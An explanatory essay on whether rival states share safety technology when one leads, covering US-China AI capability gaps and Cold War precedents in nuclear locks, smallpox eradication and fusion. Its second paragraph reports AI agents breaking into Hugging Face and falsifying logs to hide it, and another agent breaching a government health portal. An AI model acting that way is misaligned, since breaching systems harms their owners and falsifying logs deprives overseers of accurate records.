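# Cooperation between rival states when one has a technological lead

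## What a technological lead is, and how large it is in AI today

Rival states compete over advanced technology, but they sometimes work together to make it safer. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War, and American and Chinese leaders have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at their summits since 2023. The two sides in such talks are rarely equals. American companies build the most capable AI systems, Chinese companies build the next best, and this gap affects what each government will offer or reveal.

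AI accidents can cross borders, so a state with better methods of controlling AI has a selfish reason to share some of them with a rival. In 2026, the broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) reported, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The next such agent could come from a Chinese laboratory and shut down an American hospital, or the other way round. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Its owner could share it if doing so lowered the risk for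 everyone and gave away nothing sensitive.

Yet the better-equipped side often keeps such things to itself. President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China, though the two governments have agreed to keep talking and to set up a line for reporting dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the two countries may not be able to cooperate much more than this. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bucknall and colleagues describe the leader's worry that joint work may improve the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's, through the results or through the access to people and resources that the work requires.

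### Terms

The leading state is the rival that is ahead in a given technology, and the trailing state is the one behind. The gap is the distance between them, which analysts measure in months, performance or resources such as chips. Safety work means research, devices or procedures meant to prevent accidents, unauthorised use or loss of control. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

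Scholars disagree about the terms for working together. Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue the goals jointly. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were coordinating when they signed a statement in Seoul affirming a shared intent to steer AI towards its benefits, since the statement involved no joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes were collaborating when they ran a joint testing exercise. The distinction matters to a leading state because coordination obliges it to reveal very little.

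### Three kinds of lead, and when a lead is decisive

A state can be ahead in knowledge, meaning it can build something its rival cannot yet. It can be ahead in resources, which for AI means mainly advanced chips, along with money, electricity and skilled people. Or it can be ahead in deployment, meaning it uses the technology more widely in its offices, factories and armed forces.

People often infer one kind of lead from another. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, rebuts several American arguments that do this. One argument is that China will win in AI because its electricity supply is about twice that of the United States. But industry consumes almost two-thirds of that electricity, and power is of limited use to a laboratory that lacks chips. Qian considers chips and memory the binding constraint.

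A lead becomes a decisive advantage when its holder can impose its will on rivals who can no longer resist or catch up. A state with better AI models would have to turn them into a means of compelling others, such as weapons, control of an opponent's networks or an economy that outgrows everyone else's, before the trailing state closed the gap. The trailing state would also have to lack an easy way to counter this, and a nuclear arsenal that still deters might be one. A gap of eight months could be ample if the leader's models begin to build their own successors, so that AI research accelerates and the gap grows. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be widening for this reason. The same eight months could matter little if progress slows or if the rival can copy what it sees.

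Nobody can know in advance which it will be. No state has yet turned a lead in AI into that kind of power, so there is no precedent to extrapolate from. Researchers' tests of models measure success at tasks, which is only distantly related to power over another country. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, and their policies implied that larger was always better. Qian attributes this mostly to anxiety. That seems right about much of the debate, but even a calm planner would not know how large a lead is enough.

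### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates of the gap are in months. Analysts take the trailing side's best model, find the earliest model on the leading side that did equally well, and count the time between their release dates. This method leaves out how far the leading side has advanced since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model of June 2026, scored 51 on a widely used index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier. The best American model by then scored 60.

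In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because progress comes in jumps, and the first model to pass a given score usually overshoots it.

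The gap between open and closed models is distinct from the gap between Chinese and American models. Alibaba, a Chinese company, sells access to closed models, while OpenAI and Google have both released open ones. The two gaps are currently similar in size only because the best open models are Chinese. If their makers stopped releasing models openly, open models would immediately fall further behind closed ones, even though Chinese models would be no less capable. A strong open release from an American company would narrow the open-closed gap without any improvement in Chinese models. Epoch AI measures the national gap separately and finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14.

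Government testers have focused most on hacking, where misuse of a capable model does damage soonest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro like one released five months before it. The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model almost seven months older. The institute estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warns against applying this estimate to other abilities, and against assuming that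 open models will repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

The American counterpart of that institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 sets of tests to get one ability score per model. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newest OpenAI model scored 1,260, so the OpenAI model's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high.

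On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind, although CFR notes that the company's technical paper conceded a lag of three to six months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some with unpublished questions, which developers could not have prepared for, and V4 Pro did markedly worse on those. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

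CAISI's figure of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's figure of two, although CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. When NIST, its parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

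The choice of test shows up again in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier, and on hacking one released four months earlier. These are some of the underlying scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (China) | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Mythos Preview (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
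| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the maximum on the exam questions, and the gap between them has almost disappeared. On long practical tasks, the Chinese model scores about half as much as the American ones, or less.

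Another difficulty, relevant to the last column, is that estimates based on public releases leave out models that companies are using or testing in private. CAISI's comparison in May covered only publicly released models, and it has no entry for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Adding that model raises the best American score on ExploitBench from about 41 to 57. Epoch AI's table, for instance, lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased. Chinese companies may hold models back as well. Outsiders can't say which country has more in reserve, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

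Later figures differ. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind, a record low, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate rests on a single test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, and a difference of a few points on one test is weak evidence of how long it would take to catch up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual survey of the field had also found that the gap had largely closed. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

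The lead looks larger on tests of harder work. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts at building attacks, it never gained full control of a target, while the American models did so about 20 times. The assessment used few tests, but the difference is large. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on hacking. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a possible gap of nine months. The top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese one 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for part of that difference.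 Six to nine months looks like the best estimate of the lead at the end of 2026, and the hidden models are the main reason for doubt.

### Chips, money and use

The gap in resources is far wider. The Freedom Frequency's essay *America and China* (November 2026) estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity and a lead of six to nine months in models. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's forecast that China's large technology companies would invest about one-eighth as much as American ones in 2026. The team considered that comparison misleading and preferred to compare total AI spending, $220 billion in China against $840 billion in the United States, which still leaves China at about a quarter of the American level.

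A country with a seventh of the computing capacity can stay within months of the leader because matching a result takes less computation than reaching it first. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, five months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative. Followers need less computation because methods improve and spread in the meantime. They can also train their models on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this, and several of those laboratories deny it.

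A company whose model has caught up still needs chips to serve its users and try out new ideas. Qian reports that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to experiment because they lack chips. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter American rules on such rentals have reportedly delayed new GLM models, and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A country that relies on rented chips and distillation to stay within a few months of a rival can quickly fall further behind if the rival cuts off either.

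Deployment is the hardest of the three leads to measure, and the usual view is that China is ahead. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a specialist on China, said in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an essay in the American journal of that name, argues the opposite. Chinese hospitals and state enterprises announced that they had adopted DeepSeek's models in 2025, but analysts later found the adoption slow and shallow. Some smaller hospitals had no systems to collect the data the models needed, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. American firms use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. These figures measure each economy's readiness for AI more than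 its use of it, so Rudd could still be right about particular industries.

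## Sharing nuclear safety devices with rivals, 1961 to 2007

From the early 1960s the United States had nuclear safety devices that its rivals lacked or had only in cruder forms. It told the Soviet Union about the simplest of them almost at once. Thirty years later it shared much more advanced ones with Russia, but in the same period it refused them to China and Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this history as a precedent for AI, because a leading state may again want to make a rival safer to protect itself. The refusals matter as much to that comparison as the sharing, because the United States refused even though an accident with a Chinese or Pakistani weapon would have been a disaster for it too.

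### How the locks and sensors work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It keeps the weapon's arming circuit broken until someone enters the right code.

The United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in a war, and American officials first wanted the locks so that nobody there could fire one without a decision from Washington. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, writes that the locks also guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, but he gives allies as the original motivation. President Kennedy ordered the locks into service in June 1962.

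The first type, Category A, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. A thief who could try one code every second would get through all 10,000 in less than three hours. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on weapon design, lists the later improvements. A bomber's crew could operate a Category B lock from the aircraft, and later versions shut down after a limited number of wrong tries. Categories C and D both used six digits, but D accepted several codes, so commanders could release some weapons without giving away the code for others. Category F has twelve digits, several codes and a limit on tries. If a lock allows five tries, the chance of guessing the code is one in 2,000 with four digits and one in 200 billion with twelve.

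A long code doesn't protect a weapon if a thief can wire around the lock. The Category F system is therefore deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the warhead apart, and tampering with it disables the weapon. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be extremely difficult.

A PAL gives no protection against someone who has the code, or against an accident after a crew has unlocked the weapon. An environmental sensing device covers some of these cases. It measures conditions on the way to the target, such as acceleration, free fall, temperature and pressure. A missile warhead should accelerate hard at launch, then become weightless, then slow sharply as it re-enters the atmosphere. The weapon will not detonate unless the device registers these conditions in the right order and within set limits. A warhead that falls off a lorry does not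 meet them, and a thief who had stolen both a warhead and its code would still have to reproduce the conditions of a missile flight.

Designers use two components to protect a nuclear weapon against fire and lightning. A "strong link" keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. A "weak link" is an essential part of the firing system that fails in heat before the strong link does, so a fire disables the weapon while the strong link is still working.

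### Why some devices travelled and others did not

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain why American governments shared such devices with some states and not others. He used archives and 20 interviews to reconstruct four decisions, then sorted them by the complexity of the devices and by how much contact the two countries' weapons scientists already had.

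| | Little technical contact | Strong technical contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: shared | No case among the four |
| **Complex device** | China, 1990–1999: withheld; Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

The United States shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union almost entirely by talking about it. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Americans discussed them with Soviet scientists at a 1963 meeting of Pugwash, a network in which scientists from both blocs talked privately about arms control. Soviet engineers already knew how to make a combination switch. They learned from the Americans that putting one in a warhead was possible and worthwhile, but learned almost nothing about how American warheads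 worked.

The later devices were harder to share. An engineer fitting an environmental sensing device has to know how far its readings can drift, which faults appear only in tests, and which shortcuts have failed before. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and can't fully write down, so the engineer has to ask questions. The correct acceleration limits for a warhead depend on the missile that carries it, and the right place for a lock depends on the warhead's layout, so the receiving state has to describe its own weapon to get useful advice. In answering, the giving state risks explaining how someone might defeat the locks on its own weapons.

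Ding concludes that complex devices are shared only between scientists who already trust each other. Scientists who have worked together on something harmless know who is competent and which subjects the other side must keep secret. They can also assure their own governments that a question about detonators, for example, has an innocent purpose. RAND similarly concludes that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. The Russian case supports this much better than McNaughton's speech, which required hardly any contact.

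American and Russian weapons scientists already knew each other by 1994. They had measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited its two Russian counterparts in 1992, when the collapse of the Soviet Union had left them short of money and their nuclear materials poorly protected. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that shared scientific research is always the best place to start, because it builds trust. The American and Russian laboratories began with joint physics experiments. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which let their laboratories swap unclassified technical information on protecting warheads from accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Ding traces the sharing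 under this agreement until 2007.

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and its weapons scientists had almost no dealings with American ones. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that militants might get hold of a Pakistani warhead. They helped Pakistan with training and guarding its sites but did not give it advanced locks for its warheads.

A weakness of the comparison is that it treats giving the Soviet Union the idea of a lock and years of technical exchange with Russia as the same kind of sharing. McNaughton's 1962 speech was public, so if it counts as sharing PALs with the Soviet Union, the United States had shared them with China as well. China later asked for help anyway, which fits Ding's argument because it suggests that knowing about the locks was no longer enough.

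### The laboratory exchanges with China

The Chinese request came well before the period Ding studied. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, as a private citizen. He was the first Westerner to go there. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home rock samples. They asked him many questions about American weapons, but he told them very little. He carried a Chinese request for help with PALs back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, refused it and said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

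The Chinese seem to have had good reason to ask, given what the Americans later learned. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy on what they had gathered from their Chinese contacts. They concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict handling. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental explosion at a single point in its conventional explosive would produce no significant nuclear yield, and China's did not seem to meet that standard. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. Hecker and his colleagues also raised the possibility that Russia had by then helped China with PALs.

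By this time the Americans and the Chinese had been visiting each other for over a decade. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged most of the visits, and few people even in China knew of his ties to the weapons programme. In 1988 he brought five leading weapons scientists to Los Alamos, among them Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Three of them worked in foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

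Hecker took four colleagues to the main Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang in October 1994. The Chinese scientists spoke freely, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and said they were particularly interested in working together on making warheads intrinsically safe. They did not mention that they were testing a new type of warhead at Lop Nur that week. After returning home, Hecker recommended that cooperation start with scientific research, the conversion of military work to civilian use, the control of nuclear materials, and weapons safety.

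The State Department approved only cooperation on nonproliferation and on safeguarding nuclear materials. Six government bodies, including the Pentagon and the White House science office, oversaw every contact. Charles Curtis, a senior official at the Department of Energy, supported a broader programme, but most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. As part of the approved work, the two sides spent a week in June 1998 at an institute in Beijing, showing Chinese officials a complete system for protecting nuclear materials. But Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with the Chinese weapons designers, whom it would have needed for any work on warheads.

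Hecker's account supports Ding's main point. There were many visits but no joint work on warheads, and nothing like the working relationship with the Russians. But the contact with China stayed shallow partly because American officials, worried about espionage and proliferation, kept it that way. If so, Ding can't fully explain the government's attitude to China by the lack of trust between scientists, because that attitude was partly what caused the lack of trust. Washington let the Russian exchanges grow because it was more afraid of chaos in the Russian nuclear complex than of Russian spies.

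### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. The Cox Report, issued in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

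The press soon connected the accusation to Los Alamos. The government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, and a judge had him held in solitary confinement, although prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and called some of its conclusions unwarranted.

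Hecker had run the laboratory at the centre of the affair for most of the preceding years, so he has an interest in how people judge it. The government's own review, by a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, is a better guide. The panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and the panel saw no resulting change in the weapons China had deployed. It also said that contacts between laboratories could be valuable for safety, and it recommended assessing them separately before abandoning them. Congress ignored that advice, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the American weapons laboratories.

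A few years later both sides wanted to resume the cooperation but could not agree on the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of Chinese weapons research, required an American statement that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not the claim of benefit, because too many of them believed the Cox Report. Qian had personal reasons for insisting. Many people in China had believed the report too, and scientists whom the state had honoured as pioneers found that even friends and relatives now thought they had stolen their achievements.

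### Other explanations for the refusals

The Cox Report, the most obvious explanation for the Chinese case, came too late to account for most of it. The Department of Energy refused the PAL request 17 years before the report, and the State Department limited the exchanges to less sensitive subjects in the mid-1990s. Its release explains why cooperation on warheads never recovered. The suspicion of espionage behind the report was much older and probably influenced the earlier decisions.

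The legal explanation is weak for China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits its nuclear members from giving anyone nuclear weapons, but a coded lock is not a nuclear weapon. The treaty also prohibits them from helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China exploded a device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The argument is stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty treats as a state without nuclear weapons even though it has built them. American secrecy law was a further obstacle, but it applied to Russia too, and the American and Russian governments got around it by signing an agreement that covered only unclassified information.

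Fear of proliferation fits the pattern of sharing better. China was still giving nuclear assistance to Pakistan and Iran in the early 1990s, so American officials could expect that it might pass on whatever they gave it. A simple lock that ended up in Pakistan would only have made Pakistani weapons safer. The danger would have come from devices that revealed something about how to build a good warhead, and Ding's own explanation centres on much the same property. Russia was also a proliferation risk, because its unpaid scientists and badly guarded materials might have ended up anywhere, but in that case the fear was a reason to cooperate.

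Domestic politics mattered most after 1998, when members of Congress could use any contact with Chinese laboratories to attack the administration. In the mid-1990s, cautious officials limited the exchanges much more than Congress did. By late 2003, the Bush administration had good relations with China and some of its members wanted the laboratories to work together again, but its officials still would not put the necessary sentence in a letter.

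The size of the technological gap could also explain these decisions, and it bears directly on AI. Hecker describes the work with Russia as cooperation between peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, while Pakistan had only just begun testing. A leading state has less to lose, and more to learn, from a frank technical conversation with a rival who knows almost as much as it does. The gap accounts for the three decisions about complex devices as well as trust does, because the rival that American scientists knew well was also nearly level with the United States. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the leading side trusted the scientists of a rival that was far behind, and none of the four cases fits. Ding's mechanism is plausible and Hecker's experience supports it, but four decisions by one government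 cannot show that trust would have been enough to overcome a large gap.

### Fears on both sides

The giving side also worried about what else its rival might learn. Hecker thinks that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular weapons than in how the Americans ran their laboratories, trained their scientists and checked computer models against experiments. Good research methods stay useful after information about any one weapon is out of date. China later rebuilt its own weapons establishment along broadly American lines. Hecker defends the exchanges by citing this as evidence that China's progress did not come from theft. An official opposed to the exchanges could read the same passage as proof that contact with American scientists had made a rival stronger.

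The receiving state also has reasons to hesitate. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let the United States switch off their weapons. Such a suspicion is hard to remove, because the receiver would have to take the device apart and understand every component, and the giver can't allow that without revealing how its own locks work. The giver can instead explain the principle and let the receiver build its own version, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. This removes the fear of backdoors, but explaining a complex device takes long technical conversations, which suspicious governments avoid. The receiver also has to reveal how its weapons are unsafe to a state that might one day want to attack them.

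Some people object to sharing safety devices because they think safer weapons invite riskier behaviour. A state without good locks may store its warheads apart from its missiles and guard them closely. This delays any launch, but makes an accidental or unauthorised one very difficult. If the state gets reliable locks, its leaders may feel able to mount the warheads on the missiles, send them to field commanders and keep them ready to fire. Each weapon is then less likely to go off by mistake, but many more weapons are in positions where a mistake or false alarm could be fatal. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on how much the state relaxes its other precautions.

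This is a serious argument, particularly for a country like Pakistan that expects its enemy to strike quickly. But it justifies refusal only if the state cannot get the devices any other way. China did not need American permission to make its weapons safer. Hecker's Chinese hosts told him in 1994 that they wanted a few more tests for that purpose, and China claimed that its last test, in July 1996, showed it could use the safer type of explosive. The same series of tests gave China the smaller, lighter warheads needed to put several on one missile. China now has perhaps 600 warheads and is keeping its missile force at greater readiness. The United States had refused to help, and China ended up with both safer weapons and a more aggressive posture. American help might have made the weapons safer sooner, though nothing in the record suggests that it would have prevented the build-up.

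China also learned from Russia, whose weapons laboratories have worked with Chinese ones since 1992. In 2020 the head of the Chinese laboratory was still writing to his Russian colleagues about their long cooperation. As far as Hecker can tell from Russian publications, that work has dealt mostly with the science behind nuclear weapons and much less with safety and security, which the Americans had wanted to pursue.

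### The civilian route

Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes survived the Cox Report much better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities holding large amounts of radioactive material. A 2011 agreement led to a joint training centre for nuclear security, which opened outside Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes that China's civilian specialists passed these security methods on to the military sites. He concedes elsewhere that the Americans can't be sure how much the weapons complex adopted, since they lost direct contact with it in 1999.

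Weapons scientists resumed talks through a university. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, and because Stanford was not a government laboratory, General Qian's conditions did not apply to it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the technical work that Stanford and Chinese nuclear experts did together between 2014 and 2020, which included better protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Many of the Chinese participants came from the institute that does the theoretical work on China's warheads. The two sides discussed how to analyse a terrorist attack, how to trace nuclear material to its source and what North Korea's tests revealed, none of which required them to describe a Chinese or American weapon.

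Government cooperation has since broken down even on these subjects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries have met unofficially on and off since 2018, including in July 2026 at the training centre their governments had opened ten years earlier. NTI co-hosted that meeting.

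## Joint science across the Cold War divide

Sharing nuclear safety devices soon raises problems of military secrecy because the devices are parts of weapons. American and Soviet scientists also worked together on subjects where secrets were easier to avoid, or where both governments had agreed to reveal a few. They helped to eradicate smallpox, opened up research on fusion energy, joined two spacecraft in orbit and measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Soviet Union led in some of this work, and what it was willing to reveal is as informative as what the United States was willing to reveal.

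### Smallpox

The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan kept bringing in hundreds of cases a year. In May 1958, at the first World Health Organization assembly the Soviets had attended in ten years, deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov asked the organization to eradicate the disease everywhere. He offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived hot climates. In 1959 he said his country was making 100 million doses a year and could triple that. No other country could produce the vaccine on this scale.

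The American delegates showed little interest in the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox. The United States was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviets had no part, and Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes the smallpox proposal as a Soviet attempt to seize the initiative. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year. Then mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, the malaria campaign stalled, and the war in Vietnam damaged America's reputation in poor countries. President Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States could cooperate. In May 1965 he promised American help to end smallpox within ten years. His officials told audiences at home that disease bred communism, so they could also present the programme as a way to win the Cold War.

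The WHO assembly debated the full plan to eradicate smallpox for three days in 1966. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60 (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who became head of the programme, expected trouble from the Soviets, who had wanted a Russian in the job. But the Soviet delegation's leader told him they had checked him out, thought him an honest scientist and would support him fully.

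The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine used in the global campaign. The United States gave money and more than 100 technical staff. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American spending on the campaign at $32 million. The United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year to keep the disease out of the country, so once it could stop, it recovered the cost within about two years.

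When Dutch and Canadian laboratories began independent tests, they found that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. The tests were credible because neither superpower ran them. Some Soviet batches had problems too. Henderson raised these privately with Soviet officials and told his WHO colleagues not to discuss them openly, so the Soviets could fix their vaccine without public humiliation. By 1973 all the vaccine met the standard.

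Accounts of smallpox eradication centred on the superpowers leave out much of the work. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, use WHO archives to show how much happened before the Americans joined. Pakistan launched a national campaign in 1961 and India in 1962, after trials in one district of each state. Most of the early money came from national and regional budgets. This evidence corrects the common story that little happened before 1967, but it doesn't refute Manela's view that the campaign could not have succeeded without Soviet vaccine and American funds. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO assembly celebrated the end of the disease in May 1980.

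During the same years the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons, in breach of a 1972 treaty it had joined. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior programme official who defected in 1992, told the CIA that the programme had made smallpox into a weapon and stockpiled several tons of the virus, according to Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but its documents are still classified, and outsiders' knowledge of it comes mainly from scientists who worked in its civilian branch, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Atlas and Clover, in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, consider it beyond question that the Soviets developed smallpox as a weapon, though they too cite Alibekov. The claim that the Soviets developed such a weapon is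 therefore much better supported than Alibekov's figure for the stockpile.

Alibekov also accused Vector, a Siberian laboratory, of taking part. Its director, Lev Sandakhchiev, recalled in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side had suspected the other of using smallpox research for weapons even while their laboratories worked together. But he argued that, for many technical reasons, smallpox was an unlikely weapon.

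The Americans gave up little by cooperating. Smallpox vaccine contains a related, milder virus, so a country can donate or receive it without handling smallpox or disclosing any weapons work. But the campaign helped the Soviet weapons programme. It left a Moscow institute with one of the world's two largest collections of smallpox strains. And once the disease had gone, most countries stopped vaccinating, which made their populations far more vulnerable to anyone who had kept the virus as a weapon. Smallpox had been killing two million people a year, so the campaign would probably have been justified even if the Americans had known it would help the Soviet programme, though they might have kept larger stocks of vaccine.

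### Fusion

Nuclear fusion, which powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In the early 1950s the American, British and Soviet governments all kept research on controlled fusion secret, partly because a working reactor would produce neutrons that could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet nuclear programme, surprised British scientists by lecturing on the subject at Harwell, their nuclear laboratory. By September 1958, when the three countries presented their machines at a United Nations conference in Geneva, they had declassified nearly all of this research. None of them was close to a working reactor. Openness was easier because they had no military advantage to protect and were all stuck on similar problems.

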